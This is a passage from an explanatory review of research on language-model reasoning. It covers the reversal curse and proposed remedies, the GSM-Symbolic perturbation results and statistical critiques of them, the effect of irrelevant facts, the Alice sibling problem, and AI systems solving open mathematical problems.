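For Experiment 1 they invented people, so the models couldn't have read about them before. They then trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. A separate group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. The largest model, GPT-3-175B, scored as follows:

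| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent is partly a matter of scoring, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

Exact matching can also miss partial knowledge, so the researchers checked probabilities too. For facts trained with the name first, they gave the model the description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes, so strict grading can't explain the failure. Training the smallest model on a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help either.

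In Experiment 2, which used real people, GPT-4 correctly named a specified parent of a celebrity 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the researchers gave it the parent's name from these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. The second percentage covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the two percentages have different bases.

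This experiment is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. It presumably mentioned Tom Cruise's mother in articles about him far more often than it mentioned him in articles about her. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions about private individuals. The Llama-1 models, which were not trained to decline such questions, showed a similar gap.

In Experiment 3, Llama-1 models learned to follow instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" more than 80 per cent of the time, but followed instructions that put the answer before the question less than 7 per cent of the time.

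### Why learning one order need not teach the other

For the sentence "A is B", the sum that next-word training raises is

$$\log P(A) + \log P(\text{is}\mid A) + \log P(B\mid A\ \text{is})$$

To answer the reverse question, the model needs a high value for $P(A\mid B\ \text{is})$, which isn't in the sum, so training on the sentence can change that value only as a side effect. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Zhu and colleagues that training has no helpful side effect of this kind in a simplified one-layer model. In that model, one weight links A to B and another links B to A. Training strengthens only the first, so the reverse answer never becomes more probable than a random guess.

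The rules of probability don't require a model that gives "A is B" a high probability to do the same for "B is A", because the two are different strings of text. Still, writers often vary the order in which they state a fact, so the two strings tend to occur together. Berglund and colleagues argue that a good learner would learn this pattern and raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B".

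The reversal curse doesn't apply to facts in the prompt. When the researchers put the statement in the prompt, along with three solved examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The models could therefore make the inference, but they lacked a stored form of the fact that they could use in reverse, and a question that mentions only B gives them no statement to reason from. The failure is much stronger evidence about how these models learn facts than about whether they understand that "is" works both ways.

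People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one in Experiment 1.

### Reverse questions in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue, or asked the question right after the passage. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. To count as knowing a fact, a model also had to answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. The same two models failed this test on 25 to 33 per cent of the facts when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

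Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose from four options. Writing out their reasoning let models recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and not a gap in knowledge. They seem right that the model knows the fact, but this doesn't show that it had stored the reverse link. One of their examples asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall the club in the usual direction. Writing out the reasoning may help for the same reason, because a model can list likely bands and check each one, but this depends on the list including the right one.

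### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a reversed copy of every training text but kept names intact, so that "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" also appeared as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise". On an artificial task with made-up names, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from 0 to 100 per cent. Keeping names intact was essential when they were long. With five-word names, reversing the order of all the words, including those within names, gave only 2 per cent accuracy.

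The gains on real facts were smaller. After reverse training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity child of a given parent within ten tries 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent after the same amount of ordinary training. On invented biographies, reverse training let a model name nearly everyone from their full details but almost no one from a birth date alone. The name came after all the other details in the reversed text, so the model seems to have learned to predict it from all of them together.

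Another remedy is to change the training objective. In masked training, a model fills in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on invented celebrities, using reverse questions that give B and ask for A. BERT-Large, an older model built for masked training, answered 86 per cent correctly. Gemma 3 4B answered 45 per cent correctly when each training sentence followed a masked copy of itself, but scored near zero after ordinary next-word training. When the researchers stopped hiding A, so that the models never had to fill it in from B, both models' scores fell to zero.

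Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful models had stored one fact usable in both directions. They compared the network's internal activity when it was about to answer the forward question with its activity on the reverse question, and found that the two were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't distinguish the shift in activity between a fact and its reverse from the shift between that fact and certain others. In Gemma, these others included unrelated facts, while in BERT they were mainly facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored a separate entry for each direction.

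The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Both models are small, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns. The forward and reverse questions also have different answers, so activity just before the answer should differ somewhat even if the model uses the same stored fact for both.

The theory of Jeon and colleagues may seem to point the other way. They study masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order and suffer much less from the reversal curse. In their one-layer version, the support that word B at position $j$ gives to answer A in a blank at position $i$ is

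$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from the blank to B. Training on "[blank] is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same number to complete "B is [blank]". But the link from A to B is still stored separately, as $Y_{B,A}$. Both papers therefore suggest that a model learns to get from B to A only if its training makes it predict A from B.

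## Changing the numbers or adding irrelevant facts in a maths problem

GSM8K, a popular public set of school word problems, is at particular risk of contamination, meaning that its questions may appear in a model's training text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote some of these questions with new names and numbers, extra steps or irrelevant facts. Accuracy fell, and they suggested that the language models of the time were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

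They took 100 questions from GSM8K and turned each one into a template, with variables in place of the names and numbers. The pencil sum would become "[name] buys x boxes of y pencils and gives away z", with the answer xy − z and the condition that z is no larger than xy. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. Every prompt contained eight solved examples and asked the model to work step by step. These are the results for four of the 25 models, in per cent:

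| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

### New names and numbers

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, while Phi-3-mini, a small model, lost 4.3 points. A score on only 100 questions is imprecise, however. If a model's true accuracy is 85 per cent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) is

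$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{100}}\approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's drop could easily be chance.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested all 25 models and found no significant difference for 21 of them. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Two of these four results, those for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, are doubtful because the original paper lists the same average and deviation on the new questions for each model as for its instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

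Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a significant difference for nearly every model they tested because their statistical test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Phi-3-mini's score dropped by 4.3 points, which is large compared with the uncertainty of about 0.4 points in its average over the 50 new sets, but much less so once the error in the original score is included.

They also took the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If every question were an independent draw with a 79.1 per cent chance of success, the deviation would be 4.1 points, so the model varied less than chance predicts. It did so because some templates are consistently easier than others. A model that always solved some templates and always failed the rest would get the same score on every set. Romanou and colleagues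 split the variance into two parts, and only one of them, the switches between right and wrong on the same question, makes the score vary from set to set.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in performance across versions counts against the model. They conceded that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

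The reply has some merit. For Gemma2-9b-it, the observed variance is a little over half of what independent draws would give, which means that the model often solved one version of a template and failed another, even though the researchers removed the randomness of sampling by always taking its most probable next token. But the reply supports only the claim about consistency, not the claim that accuracy fell. It also sets a standard that a competent but fallible solver would miss. Someone who knows the method but makes a mistake on one problem in 20 would average 95 per cent and vary by about 2 points from set to set, which is close to GPT-4o's average of 94.9 per cent and variation of 1.9 points.

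### Larger numbers and other causes

The new questions were also slightly harder. In one template, the original question involved 62 toys, but the new versions always had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this alone would lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that template by 4.5 points, compared with an overall drop of 5.9, but would hardly affect Llama3-8b.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors explain little of the drop in accuracy. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written working and found that 98.9 per cent were right on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new questions. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell by 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors probably account for some of the drop but not most of it.

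Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and separated the two influences with a regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 V+\beta_2\gamma+u_t$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and $u_t$ represents how easy template $t$ is for the model. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. It is about 2.1 for the pencil sum with 4, 6 and 5, and about 2.7 with 7, 8 and 9.

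Without $\gamma$ in the regression, the new versions had a significant effect on 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the effect is probably real for some models. When $\gamma$ was included, the effect was no longer significant for four of those eight.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the solved examples to look for causes. Phi-2 no longer showed the effect when it could write a Python program and leave the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble calculating. In gemma-2b, the effect disappeared when the model listed the given quantities before solving, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. The effect in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral appeared only with the original format and had no clear link to large numbers. The researchers attribute it to patterns learned from training data.

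These diagnoses are tentative, since each depends on whether one model's result crosses a significance threshold. The study also doesn't test the effect of adding irrelevant facts, or include frontier models. But it gives good reason to doubt that a single cause, such as an inability to reason, explains all the drops.

If contamination led a model to memorise some of the original questions, its original score was too high, and its score on the new versions is a better measure of its ability. Even if contamination explained Phi-3-mini's whole drop, the model still solved about 81 per cent of problems whose exact numbers it was unlikely to have seen.

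### Added steps

The results for added clauses are weak evidence of brittleness, because the clauses make the problems harder. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The first added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10. A competent solver would also make more mistakes on the longer versions.

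Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added clause. Phi-3-mini lost 17 points with the first and 26 with the second. If every step had the same chance of error, each loss would be smaller than the last. But the second clause, a discount, adds more work than the first because it involves comparing the bill with a threshold and then working out a percentage. The steeper fall may only reflect that extra difficulty.

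### Irrelevant facts

GSM-NoOp, the version with irrelevant facts, produced the largest drops, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops were significant for every model. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

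This is the same mistake as subtracting the red pencils, and it looks like shallow competence. In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually belongs in the calculation. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant fact did not help most of them, although a few weaker models did much better.

However, some of these facts may be ambiguous. Most people would presumably count small kiwis as kiwis, but another question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might reasonably take the "if" to mean that it matters and subtract the donated items.

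*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation by rerunning the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic team worked, never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new irrelevant facts for 945 questions. Accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check the facts, and it judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On the questions with those facts, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

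GPT-4o was the version available when the GSM-Symbolic paper came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain its good result. The 117 questions are too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points, but enough to detect a loss of 30 points.

The checking may have been too strict. For example, it removed "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a competent solver would ignore when the question gives the current price. A second model kept 36 per cent of the facts, while GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent, and the two often disagreed about individual cases. If a language model removes every fact that might mislead a solver, it may also remove fair tests of whether solvers can ignore irrelevant facts. Neither study gave the questions to people, which would be the most direct way to find out which facts are ambiguous.

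### Longer distractions and changed conditions

Longer irrelevant passages did lower the scores of reasoning models from 2025. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added unrelated documents, old chats or misleading text written to resemble the question. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, an unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7 to 81.3 per cent, or about two problems. Misleading text lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 76.0 to 41.4 per cent, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 93.0 to 90.0. The paper's headline drop of 80 per cent is in a small model's combined score on 11 tests, so it is a poor guide to stronger models' performance on maths.

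Models can also give too little weight to a detail that matters. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one phrase in elementary problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could lose 60 per cent of their performance. This loss is better evidence of memorised solutions than a small drop when only the numbers change, because the models seem to have answered the familiar question instead of the one they were given.

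Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found something similar in programming. They swapped words such as "max" and "min" in 50 problems and checked whether the models' programs still passed the tests for the original problem. About 46 per cent did, and reasoning models were no better at adapting. Some of the prompts were contradictory because the name of the requested function still described the original task. When the researchers used a neutral name instead, the share fell to 34 per cent. A program that failed the old tests also counted as adapted, even if it didn't solve the new problem.

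### The Alice problem

Accuracy can swing widely even without a distractor. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a short question: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

GPT-4o was right 59 per cent of the time on average across four choices of small numbers, compared with 51 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 48 per cent for GPT-4. In 60 attempts at each choice, GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that wide, and neither can difficult arithmetic, because none of the numbers was larger than 7.

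The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The swings mostly disappeared, so the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. But they did not reliably combine these steps to answer the original question.

Contamination affected this test too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the problem became public, did well on it but much worse on a close variant that was still unpublished. The researchers got the same pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem, although that doesn't prove that Claude was trained on it.

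Early reasoning models did better than conventional models on a variant about friends, but most were still unstable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 per cent on it and 80 per cent on AIME 2024. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 0.3 per cent on the friends problem, despite scoring 73 per cent on AIME. By contrast, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent across this variant and two harder ones, and their scores fluctuated only slightly. Testing a handful of templates can show that a model has a blind spot, but not how common such blind spots are. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

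### A small drop on AIME 2026

In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the 30 problems of AIME 2026 without changing the numbers. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0 to 86.7 per cent, a difference of one problem. The standard error of a 90 per cent score on 30 problems is about 5.5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence for their claim that the result confirms such changes affect models. The smaller K2-Horizon-7B solved three fewer problems, which is also weak evidence.

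Both models solved every problem, paraphrased or not, as part of a system that wrote a formal proof of each answer, checked it with the program Lean and sent mathematical errors back to the model for another attempt.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions. The AI systems of 2026 can reason by that definition. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems in a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. No training text contained these proofs, because nobody had found them yet.

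The 2024 claim was about the models of its time, so the successes of later models don't directly refute it. But Mirzadeh and colleagues also expected that more training data would not improve reasoning in language models, and that prediction now looks wrong. Current models have proved new theorems, which anyone citing GSM-Symbolic as evidence that these models can't reason would need to explain.

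A model that solves an open problem is not necessarily reliable on easy ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems in 2026 and published results on 372 of them. A success rate of 9 per cent is extraordinary for open problems, but a model that solved 9 per cent of school sums would be useless. In research, one correct proof is enough, and mathematicians or a proof checker can discard the failures, whereas someone who asks a model a single question gets its mistakes as well.

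With proof checking, the small model K2-Horizon-7B solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, after an average of 5.7 corrections per problem. Without proof checking, it got a fifth of the much easier AIME problems wrong. Research problems also tend to state their conditions precisely, while the kiwi question requires judging which everyday details matter.

To establish that a model is reliable on easy problems, researchers would have to test it on many of them and count every failure. A model that answered 100 school problems without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 3 per cent, because that result rules out only higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row.
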